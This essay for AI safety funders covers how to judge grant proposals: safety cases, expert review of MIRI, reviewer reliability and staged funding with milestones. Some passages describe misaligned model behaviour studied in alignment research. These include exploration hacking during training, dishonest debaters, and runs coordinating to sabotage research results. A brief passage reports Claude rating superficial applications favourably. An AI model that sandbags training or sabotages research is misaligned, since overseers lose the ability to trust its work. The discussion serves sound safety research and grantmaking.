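The AI Risk Mitigation Fund puts theory of change first among the factors it considers. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the fund asks for "a concrete vision" of how the work could contribute to a safe transition to advanced AI, but will still support a sufficiently good project with a vaguer case.

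Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* covers particular links without using the term "theory of change". It asks how important the results would be if the project succeeded, how likely the project is to succeed, and whether very similar work would happen soon anyway. An ordinary chain leaves out the last question. If another team has a 50 per cent chance of building the same probe at about the same time, the grant is worth roughly half of what the chain implies.

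### A stricter chain: the safety case for debate

A link in a theory of change can be merely plausible. A safety case has to meet a higher standard, because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer has to support every claim with evidence, either directly or through smaller claims, and explain why the evidence is sufficient. The writer also lists "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the argument.

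*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for a system that doesn't exist yet. Two AI systems debate, narrowing their argument to smaller disputed points until a human can judge one, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent. In experiments, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the benefit has not carried over to cases with little or no such gap.

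The imagined system does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes, such as sabotaging the company's research with false results. Four claims support it:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
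| Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can | Open | Nobody knows how to show that a model has not deliberately avoided good strategies during training |
| A system that debates this well is rarely wrong | Open | It needs a proof that the debate format works, as well as human judges without serious systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low during use | Supported in principle | Training continues during use, but the company must show that it has set this up correctly |
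| The system can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors | Partly supported | Isolation and resets limit the damage, but the sketch works through only one of three threats |

Buhl and colleagues are unusually frank about the gaps in their argument. They think the main way training could go wrong is "exploration hacking", in which a model deliberately avoids good strategies, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. They also leave the evidence blank for the assumption that small changes in the debaters' probabilities will not change the final answer. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

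A dishonest debater can also exploit a known weakness of the debate format by offering an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in any practical amount of computing time. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer format, in which one debater breaks the answer into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. They believe this format makes the trick a losing strategy, but a finished safety case would need a proof of that.

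The claim about harm depends on how errors cluster as well as on how many there are. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, makes errors in 0.1 per cent of them, and needs ten bad actions in one run to sabotage a paper. Ten runs would contain about ten errors. One error in each run would do no harm, but a system that could save all ten for a single run would succeed. The resets are meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues list as a defeater that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same underlying system makes the choices in each.

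The sketch is limited to settings where a few mistakes cannot do great harm, and Buhl and colleagues doubt that this will be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. It is useful to a funder because it turns "debate will help align superhuman AI" into a list of missing results. A project that improves human judging would strengthen the claim about accuracy, but the case would still fail if models could hold back strategies during training. AISI based the alignment part of its research agenda on the sketch.

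*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for straying from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers tend to write theirs to justify a system that a company has already built. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which was written before the system existed, but a funder could go further and ask for a list of hazards before a list of reassuring claims. Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining several independent arguments, so that a flaw in one need not invalidate the whole case. This works only if the arguments have different flaws, since two methods that rely on the same human judges can fail together.

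### The Shallow review as a table of agendas

A funder with a chain still has to find out who is working on each link. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, is a useful place to start. Arb Research produced it with money from Coefficient Giving, and it covers work published in the year to 30 November 2025. It sorts around 800 links into research agendas, and a website adds fields such as a theory of change, the general approach, some of the people involved and an estimate of full-time staff. A few rows give an idea of the range:

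| Agenda | What it tries to do | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into concepts people can interpret | 44 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model is lying | 11 |
| Debate | Get reliable work from untrusted debaters | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 4 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety process works given enough resources | 4 |

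According to the entry on lie detectors, some researchers count a statement as a lie only if the model intends to deceive, while others require only that the model believe the statement is false. The funder should ask the team which definition its invented probe uses, because a probe that works under one definition may fail under the other.

The website also matches agendas to a list of core problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* counts 24 agendas that might help with the difficulty of specifying human values, and 6 that address the risk that a capable system might resist correction. A funder could use these counts to look for neglected links. However, the problems come from one school of thought, and the reviewers count an agenda if they guess that it would help if it succeeded.

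The review says that its writers aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. It also says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so a low count may mean that researchers are ignoring a problem or that they haven't yet found anything to publish. Some of its theories of change are not specific to the agenda. The entries on *Inoculation prompting*, which asks a model for mild misbehaviour during training, and *Inference-time steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, give virtually the same theory of change. It lists optimistic assumptions about AI in general, such as that things will be "generally smooth", and doesn't explain why either technique would help.

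A commenter from AE Studio reported that the review's entry on the company gave made-up titles for three of the company's outputs and listed a critique that didn't exist. A funder should therefore use the review to find people and papers, and then read the papers. The review is also a year old, which is a long time in this field.

### Whether the method works

Applicants can write a tidy theory of change when a funder asks for one, as they did with impact statements, and a chatbot can write one in seconds. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on making AI systems willing to accept correction, predicts that most applicants will write to persuade and that many "will outright lie". The manager also accepts that publishing the fund's thinking makes it easier to imitate. When the manager asked Claude, an AI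 model, for a second opinion, it favoured two applications that cited the manager's work in ways the manager found superficial, and it continued to favour them after the manager pushed it to be less charitable. Two cases are very little evidence, and nobody knows whether Claude or the manager was right, but they are a reason to be careful about letting an AI score theories of change.

A chain written to win funding can still be useful, because the funder can check it. A reviewer can verify "Evidence: pilot on one small model" but not a vague promise of safe superintelligence. The funder can also talk to applicants, as the corrigibility fund's manager did in video calls with the finalists who seemed hardest to judge. Asking "what would you do if the probe missed every unplanted lie?" should quickly show whether the team has thought about that link.

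Honesty can also put applicants at a disadvantage. Weiss warned that people who state their assumptions openly expose themselves to attack. An applicant who writes "none" under evidence may lose to one who cites weak evidence. Reviewers can reduce this risk by giving credit to applicants who identify a gap in the evidence and propose a test to address it.

Exploratory work may have no chain. Someone trying to work out what "deception" should mean for an AI system can't list the steps from a definition to safe superintelligence, and would have to invent them if the funder required them. The corrigibility fund's manager wants this kind of philosophical work and was disappointed that almost nobody proposed it. The funder can ask for a shorter chain that states the possible answers and what somebody would do differently depending on which is right. If every answer leads to the same next step,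 the question probably isn't worth a grant. The funder should also keep exploratory grants small, or applicants with a weak chain will call their work exploratory.

The evidence that these reviews improve funding decisions is thin. Weiss wrote in 1995 that, with so few large evaluations of this kind, it was "probably premature to make grandiose promises". Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, examined six published evaluations and found that evaluators did not always explain how the data related to the theory. The method did have some successes, such as identifying unnecessary parts of a programme. Coryn and colleagues later examined how closely 45 evaluations followed the method's principles. In *Theory-Based Evaluation*, a ten-year retrospective, Rogers found that theories of change had become commonplace but that evaluators often used them simplistically.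 This work concerns programme evaluation, and none of it tests whether funders who review theories of change pick better research.

For a large grant, the method is probably still worth using, because a few days of a reviewer's time cost little compared with the grant. For a grant of a few thousand dollars, it may be enough to check the final outcome and the weakest link. AISI could also produce some of the missing evidence. If its reviewers recorded which links they doubted in the 60 funded projects, it could check in a few years whether those were the links that failed.

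## Getting a judgement from expert reviewers

A funder that has a theory of change knows which links to check but may not know enough to judge them, so it asks experts. The best-documented example in alignment dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of the reviews, and MIRI published its replies, along with predictions it had made before the reviews came in.

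### The 2016 review of MIRI

In its main programme at the time, agent foundations, MIRI looked for a mathematical account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. It wanted a theory that lets a system reason reliably about systems like itself, and another that covers "logical uncertainty", which is uncertainty about facts that mathematics already determines. For example, nobody has worked out the 10^100th digit of pi, so it seems sensible to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires the correct digit to have a probability of one and the others zero.

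The bridging argument was that developers who cannot say what good reasoning is will make mistakes when they design a powerful AI system, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic. MIRI hoped its theorems would help designers the way ordinary probability theory already helps people who work on machine learning, but it didn't expect anyone to build an AI out of them.

The funder reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered noteworthy. It asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers. These were sensible reasons, but they meant that the five were not simply MIRI's best work. MIRI had also submitted a paper that its director, Nate Soares, thought had at least a 40 per cent chance of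 impressing outside reviewers, a higher chance than he gave any of the papers they saw. The funder left it out because it didn't meet the other criteria.

Four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each paper. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on "logical induction", and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole.

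The outside academics judged whether each argument was sound, whether the result was new, how hard it would be for someone else to reach, and whether it improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The funder asked the advisers, not the academics, about AI risk. It asked them whether the obstacle that worries MIRI is real and, if so, how much each paper does to address it.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the answers for three of the papers:

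| Subject of the paper | How hard, according to outsiders | Promise for AI safety, according to advisers |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that reasons about its own logic | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need under a year | "Fairly typical" (one adviser); "less promising than usual" (another) |
| Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
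| Prediction when answers arrive after unlimited delays | A couple of weeks for an expert (one reviewer); a day or two for a competent graduate student (another) | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

The theorem-prover paper shows why a funder should ask about quality and relevance separately. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

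The funder concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also concluded, much more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

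### Why MIRI still received $500,000

The funder had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. It gave that much partly because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, so the verdict could be wrong, and partly because MIRI had just started a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning. Its other reasons did not depend on the reviewed papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail, it brought technical people into the field, and its staff had given a lot of time to the review.

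Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any grant from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". This is reasonable for a foundation, but anyone who saw only the grant would have learned very little about the review. A funder that gives a grant partly for reasons other than the research should list those reasons separately, or other donors may take the grant as an endorsement of the research agenda.

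### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews arrived, the funder asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave the paper on delayed answers an 8 per cent chance of a "good" verdict from outsiders, and the paper on mathematical probabilities a 20 per cent chance. In his published response, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), he conceded many of the criticisms and agreed with "pretty much all" of one of the harshest reviews. He said that neither paper was compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the incompatibility between the simplest methods for achieving the two papers' aims, and attempts to combine the methods' advantages led to logical induction.

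Soares thought the main disagreement lay outside the papers. He expected it to be very hard to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research could change which kind of AI was developed first. The advisers seemed to doubt both, and nobody could settle either question by reading five results. Soares added that MIRI chose its problems partly by mathematical intuition, which is very hard to pass on.

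The reply is partly fair but hard to test. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, an unimpressed reviewer is not evidence either way, and the funder needs to know what would count as evidence. The funder had invited MIRI to propose a better test but in the end saw no compelling alternative.

One critic later said it was hard to imagine a fairer hearing, given Dewey's 100 hours and his earlier work with MIRI. Soares replied that he had explained the agenda badly. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and his summary contained many misunderstandings. A funder can catch such misunderstandings earlier by asking the reviewer to write out the bridging argument in the first week and the team to correct it.

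### Dewey's estimate and the second grant

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment. He gave the agenda about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI, assuming that it matured and that little other alignment research took place. He then halved that figure because he thought other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback, would probably leave little for the agenda to add. MIRI's staff were much more optimistic. Dewey considered them thoughtful, so he believed it would be wrong to put the chance that their views were closer to the truth than his as low as 1 per cent.

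Dewey counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the agenda. But he acknowledged MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample, since it had won few advocates among philosophers and he still believed it was good philosophy. He favoured keeping MIRI at about its current size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It had two main reasons. An outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

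If most projects fail and a few matter enormously, one excellent researcher's enthusiasm may be better evidence than mild approval from a dozen others. This reviewer was also judging a result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016. But a funder that keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast. If every reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of loving a paper regardless of its merit, the chance that at least one of twelve will love it is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 per cent. The funder should decide beforehand how many people to ask and how much weight to give one strong "yes".

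### What MIRI's later verdict says about the review

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares admitted that a major research project had "largely failed". He was writing about directions that MIRI began in 2017, which sought a basis for alignable AI that did not rely on current machine learning methods. The failure doesn't vindicate the 2016 reviewers, because they had assessed different research. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI went on publishing work in the style of agent foundations.

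By the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the organisation expected to prioritise policy and communications over research. It thought the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to make progress fast enough, but that judgement doesn't assess the five results either.

The second grant was general support, and for most of the three years it covered, MIRI's largest focus was the 2017 directions, which it mostly kept private. A glowing review of logical induction therefore helped to fund research that the reviewer had probably never seen. A funder that wants its review to apply to the work it is paying for has to review the plan as well as past papers.

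The advisers' warning about deep learning looks right so far, since the most capable AI systems of 2026 are deep-learning systems. This makes the agenda less likely to help, but doesn't show that it won't. A single case also can't show whether Dewey's 10 per cent estimate was accurate, because he already gave the agenda a 90 per cent chance of not helping much. A funder would need many such forecasts and records of what happened, which alignment funders mostly lack.

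### Who should review

MacKenzie's certainty trough, an idea from his study of nuclear missile guidance, suggests that the people most confident in a method will be those who rely on it but didn't produce it. In alignment, these would include researchers who have adopted a method without testing it, staff at friendly organisations, and other funders. They are also the easiest references to find. They can say whether they would use the lie-detecting probe, but a funder who wants to know whether it works should ask someone who has built similar probes and seen them fail, and someone who favours another approach.

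The trough is only a tendency, and MIRI only partly fits it. Soares was modest about individual papers, as the pattern predicts for someone who produces knowledge, but MIRI was far more confident in its agenda than most of the outsiders. Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood something the others missed, or spending years on a question may lead people to think it matters.

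People who know the work well enough to judge it usually have a stake in it. When the funder asked one adviser for approaches better suited than MIRI's, the adviser listed work by Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the four advisers, and called the list "a very biased sampling of the literature". Dewey's preferred alternative to agent foundations also drew heavily on Christiano's ideas. In such a small field, a funder that excluded everyone with a stake might have no reviewers left who understood the work.

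### How far reviewers agree

The two outside reviewers of the paper on delayed answers disagreed about facts as well as taste. One knew of no other paper on unlimited delays, while the second listed related papers and pointed to an existing theorem that covered some unlimited delays. The second reviewer also found specific gaps in the main proof. Soares had said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect, but he accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. Both reviewers thought the result had little significance, so the funder would have received much the same verdict from either one alone, but it would have learned about the theorem only from the second.

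Larger studies are less reassuring. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement about their quality. The reviewers had the same instructions but did not agree on how to turn strengths and weaknesses into a score. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals. Erosheva and colleagues (2021) showed that agreement can appear to be zero within such a narrow group even if reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range of applications. Reviewers may therefore be able to pick out weak proposals even if they cannot rank the strong ones.

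Extra reviewers help if they agree at all. If two reviewers' scores typically correlate at r, the reliability of an average of k reviewers is

> k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the reliability is 0.2 for one reviewer, 0.43 for three and 0.75 for twelve. With a correlation of zero, the reliability is zero for any number of reviewers. The formula also treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, but reviewers who share a mistaken view of future AI will agree and still be wrong.

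### The complaint about missing scores

In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had run out of money, accused the main AI safety funders of judging grants by intuition. He wrote mainly about governance grants, which pay for policy research and advocacy. He had approached Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and none gave him a score or a benchmark.

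He had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many homes as it had pledged. He wanted AI safety funders to write similar rubrics and to explain in writing any decision to override the result.

He sent the five funders a draft a week before publishing. Several people offered factual corrections, which he thought didn't affect the main point. He also learned that his request to meet the manager of the Long-Term Future Fund had landed in a spam folder. Another manager at the fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately used people with different principles. A third manager had once suggested estimating how much each project reduces the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too difficult. One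 grantmaker warned that applicants would game explicit targets, for instance by arranging hundreds of low-value meetings with congressional staff.

The accusation was somewhat too broad. Open Philanthropy had published criteria for governance grants, including theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness, though it weighed them "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold. Longview said it attached numerical predictions to the grants it recommended. In technical alignment, AISI's Alignment Project published five criteria. But the critic couldn't find a written rule at any of the five funders that connected the criteria to the scores. He was an interested party, but the rejection letters he received support him, because they gave general impressions and no scores.

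A points system works well when a funder can count the outcome it wants, such as homes. An alignment funder can count papers, but awarding points for them would encourage applicants to produce papers whether or not they advance alignment. Pier and colleagues found that reviewers with the same instructions still used the scale differently, which is another reason for caution. Written criteria are still worth having for more modest reasons. They make it harder for a reviewer to change the standard between applications, and they show applicants what the funder is looking for.

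### Waiting for proposals or commissioning them

Reviewers can only judge the projects that reach them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) distinguishes "passive" grantmaking, where staff assess the proposals that arrive, from "active" grantmaking, where they decide what the field needs and look for someone to do it. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's governance team, reports that the organisation paused its open call for governance proposals partly to free staff for active work.

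Staff time for assessing proposals is scarce. Hazell estimates, with low confidence, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. Hazell also regularly saw plausible proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly. Closing an open call frees some staff time, but the funder then hears less from people it doesn't know and is less likely to find approaches its own staff would never have thought of, such as agent foundations. Hazell describes active grantmaking as often poorly scoped, and says that people who aren't strong self-starters can waste a lot of time on it.

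Other people in the 2026 debate want to separate the idea from the applicant. An open call normally requires one person to find a gap in the field, design a project and be the right person to run it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, accepts proposals from people who don't expect to lead the project. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, then helps look for funding and a leader.

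Commissioning creates a problem for an audit because the grantmaker may have written the bridging argument. If a programme officer has the idea for a lie-detecting probe and persuades a team to build it, the officer is effectively an applicant. Someone else should choose the reviewers and make the decision, though this takes up another grantmaker's time and grantmakers are scarce.

### A review design and its costs

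Suppose the team with the probe asks for $200,000. The funder could hire three reviewers: a researcher who has built similar detectors, a machine learning professor with no stake in alignment, and an alignment researcher who favours a different approach. They score up to three things from 0 to 10:

- **Quality:** would the team do the work well, and would the result be new?
- **Relevance:** is lying by AI systems an important part of the whole problem?
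- **Bridging argument:** if it is, would catching planted lies in larger models help to prevent it?

| Reviewer | Quality | Relevance | Bridging argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector builder | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Machine learning professor | 7 | not asked | not asked |
| Researcher with another approach | 7 | 6 | 8 |

The two reviewers who scored the bridging argument gave it 2 and 8. The average of all seven scores is 6.4, which suggests mild approval and doesn't show this disagreement. Perhaps the detector builder has seen probes fail on lies that nobody planted, and the other reviewer expects this probe to succeed. In that case, the funder could pay for the $20,000 trial on unplanted lies before deciding. If both had given a 5, the average would be the same, but the funder wouldn't know which experiment to run.

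Separate scores lengthen the form, and busy experts skip questions. One of the outsiders in the MIRI review left five questions unanswered. Showing reviewers' disagreement also makes the decision harder, because someone has to read their reasons and find out what they disagree about instead of sorting applications by a single number.

The funder should also pay a fourth person to argue against the grant, and should let the team respond. This person's job is to find the proposal's weakest point, so the funder should not count their conclusion as a vote. Unusual ideas are easier to attack than familiar ones, so a funder that gives good attacks too much weight will end up with a conventional set of grants.

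All four reviewers should declare any jobs, joint papers, friendships or competing agendas that could create a conflict of interest before they see the proposal. Declaring a conflict takes almost no effort, but removing the person who has it can weaken the review. The MIRI review avoided one possible conflict by leaving out older papers, so the reviewers never judged them.

The review would cost $7,200, or 3.6 per cent of the grant, at $150 an hour, with eight hours for each of the three reviewers, twelve for the opponent and a three-hour meeting for all four. One Manifund regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of a researcher's time. For a grant that small, the funder could ask one knowledgeable person the same three questions in a half-hour call.

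## Paying in stages, with milestones and stop conditions

When reviewers disagree about a bridging argument and nobody can settle it without doing some of the work, the funder can pay in stages. A milestone is a result the team must reach before the funder pays more, and a stop condition is a result that ends the funding. The funder and the team write both down before the first payment. The $20,000 trial of the lie-detecting probe on unplanted lies was a small example, because the $200,000 grant would follow only if the probe passed.

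*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) compares paying in stages to what economists call real options. The funder keeps the right to delay, abandon, shrink, expand or redirect a project, and that right is worth more when the outcome is very uncertain.

### Heilmeier's questions

The best-known checklist for planning such a project comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. George Heilmeier, who ran it from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency still uses for every proposed research programme. In paraphrase, the list in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* is:

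1. What are you trying to do? Use no jargon.
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What could go wrong?
6. How much money does it need?
7. When will it be finished?
8. Which "exams", halfway through and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

The team with the probe could answer the exam question with a test on planted lies, and the "who cares?" question with safe superintelligence. Both answers could be honest, but the funder could not learn from the exams whether the work leads to the promised difference. A funder who uses the list should therefore ask for at least one exam that tests a step between the project's direct results and that difference.

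DARPA's reputation is not strong evidence for strict milestones. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the agency focused mostly on backing the right people in the 1960s and 1990s, and emphasised "go/no-go" reviews under Heilmeier and again under Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2008. The computer network that grew into the internet dates from the 1960s, before the agency emphasised these reviews.

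### Four kinds of milestone

| Kind of milestone | Example for the probe | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Resources in place | The team hires two researchers and secures computing power | The work can start |
| Outputs delivered | The team publishes its code and a paper | The team finishes what it starts |
| Subproblem solved | The probe catches 80% of planted lies in three larger models and wrongly flags at most 5% of true answers | The method works under the original simplification |
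| Result holds without a simplification | The probe does as well on lies nobody planted, in a model another team built | The bridging argument has survived a test |

Only the last of these milestones tests the bridging argument. The team could meet all the others with a probe that has just learned to recognise planted lies. Those milestones are still useful, since a team that can't hire anybody won't get far, but the funder shouldn't treat meeting them as evidence for the promise. To write a milestone of the last kind, the funder first has to find the simplification that makes the subproblem solvable, as in the five questions about the bridging argument.

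The funder also has to decide what happens when a score falls between the pass mark and the level that ends the grant. If 80 per cent is a pass and anything below 50 per cent ends the grant, the funder and the grantee will argue over a score of 65 per cent unless the agreement covers it. The agreement could allow one repeat of the test, at a fixed price, and end the grant if the second score is also below 80 per cent.

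### What a good milestone is worth

A funder who pays for ten $10 million projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, spends $100 million and expects one success.

Now suppose the funder pays $1 million first and the other $9 million only if the project passes a milestone. The milestone passes 80 per cent of the projects that would succeed and 20 per cent of the rest, so the chance of a pass is

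> 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The expected cost is $1 million plus 26 per cent of $9 million, or $3.34 million. The chance that the project passes and then succeeds is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. Dividing the cost by that chance gives about $42 million per success.

If the milestone tests only the easy part of the project, many more doomed projects will pass. The last row of the table assumes 70 per cent do.

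| Plan | Expected cost | Chance of success | Cost per success | Chance of success after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everything at once | $10 million | 10% | $100 million | – |
| Milestone tests the bridging argument | $3.34 million | 8% | about $42 million | 31% |
| Milestone tests the easy part | $7.39 million | 8% | about $92 million | 11% |

Passing the easy milestone raises the chance of success only from 10 to 11 per cent.

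In both staged plans, the funder also stops a fifth of the projects that would have succeeded. With the better milestone, staging saves $6.66 million per project and lowers the chance of success by 2 percentage points. If the funder has no other use for the savings, paying everything at once is better when a success is worth more than $333 million, and someone who thinks a project might prevent a global catastrophe will value success far above that. But if there are other projects as good as this one, $10 million pays for about three of them in stages, with 0.24 expected successes instead of the 0.1 expected from funding one project all at once.

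### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modelled partly on DARPA, has published enough about one of its programmes to show what paying in stages can and can't do. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which ARIA calls a programme thesis, sets out the plan for the £59 million programme.

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, proposed using powerful AI to help experts build a mathematical model of a system such as an electricity grid and define harm precisely within it. AI would also train a controller for the system and search for a proof that the chance of harm stays below an agreed limit. A simple, trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the controller. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

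The programme had three strands, each meant to answer an objection. The first would build the modelling language and proof checker, to answer sceptics who say nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second, on machine learning, would show that AI trained to meet such a specification could outperform ordinary systems. The third would get an organisation to use the result. Dalrymple wrote that success in all three would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

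The planned demonstration was much narrower, an AI tool that improves on existing operations in at least one field, such as grid balancing. The bridging argument was that demonstrations like this would create a scientific consensus, and rival powers could then agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. In Dalrymple's model, that agreement required the whole effort to take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. These conditions are unusually specific for an alignment promise, but a working grid controller would have shown little about whether governments and companies would join such an agreement.

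ARIA split the machine-learning strand into phases. It first paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals. In June 2025, its call for second-phase proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single nonprofit based in Britain. Applicants had to propose technical milestones, which ARIA would finalise with the winner, and find at least £3.6 million elsewhere. They also had to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and forecast how the scores would rise over two years, taking account of general progress in AI. The forecast was a useful requirement because it helped show what the grant would add.

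ARIA never made the award. Dalrymple explains why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not select no team. When he mentioned this to colleagues, the agency's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

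The phases let ARIA stop before it had committed the £18 million. But the interview describes a decision that came out of a conversation and mentions no stop condition. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. If the call had specified which results from general-purpose models would cancel the award, somebody would have been checking for them, and applicants could have judged the risk before writing proposals of up to 50 pages. Of the two reasons for stopping, rapid AI progress might make the strand unnecessary, while a lack of good teams would only make it hard to carry out.

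ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the applications strand too, though it let the existing projects finish. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original plan depended on that hypothesis, because a gatekeeper offers much less protection when people can get equally powerful AI without one.

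In May 2026 a new director, Ammann, set out the second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann moved the £18 million into the tools and judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims at "societal resilience", beginning with cybersecurity. Its tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents produce software with proofs that it meets its specification. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

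ARIA did not test whether a dedicated team could train controllers that come with proofs and beat existing ones. It decided that general AI progress had overtaken the need for such a team, but this was a forecast and did not demonstrate that general-purpose models can do the job. The assumption that AI companies would keep dangerous models restricted was tested when they released capable ones, and ARIA concluded that it was false. A smaller promise has since replaced the original one of a path to safe transformative AI. The programme's usefulness now depends partly on leading models staying safe enough to steer, although safe AI was originally something it would help to bring about. Ammann lists as an open question whether those models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

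The smaller promise is easier to check. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems as a demonstration, and a 2026 funding call included money for teams that try to break verified components. Their attacks can show whether the assumptions behind a proof hold on a real machine. Anyone compiling a base rate should record the 2024 promise as dropped before a full test and score the 2026 promise separately, because even an excellent firewall in 2027 wouldn't fulfil the 2024 promise.

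### Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving committed most of its money for Resolution at the start. Geoffrey Irving leads the nonprofit, which Timaeus and researchers from AISI's alignment team joined. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever and says that where conviction is high, "we want to bet big from the start".

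Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million conditional on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

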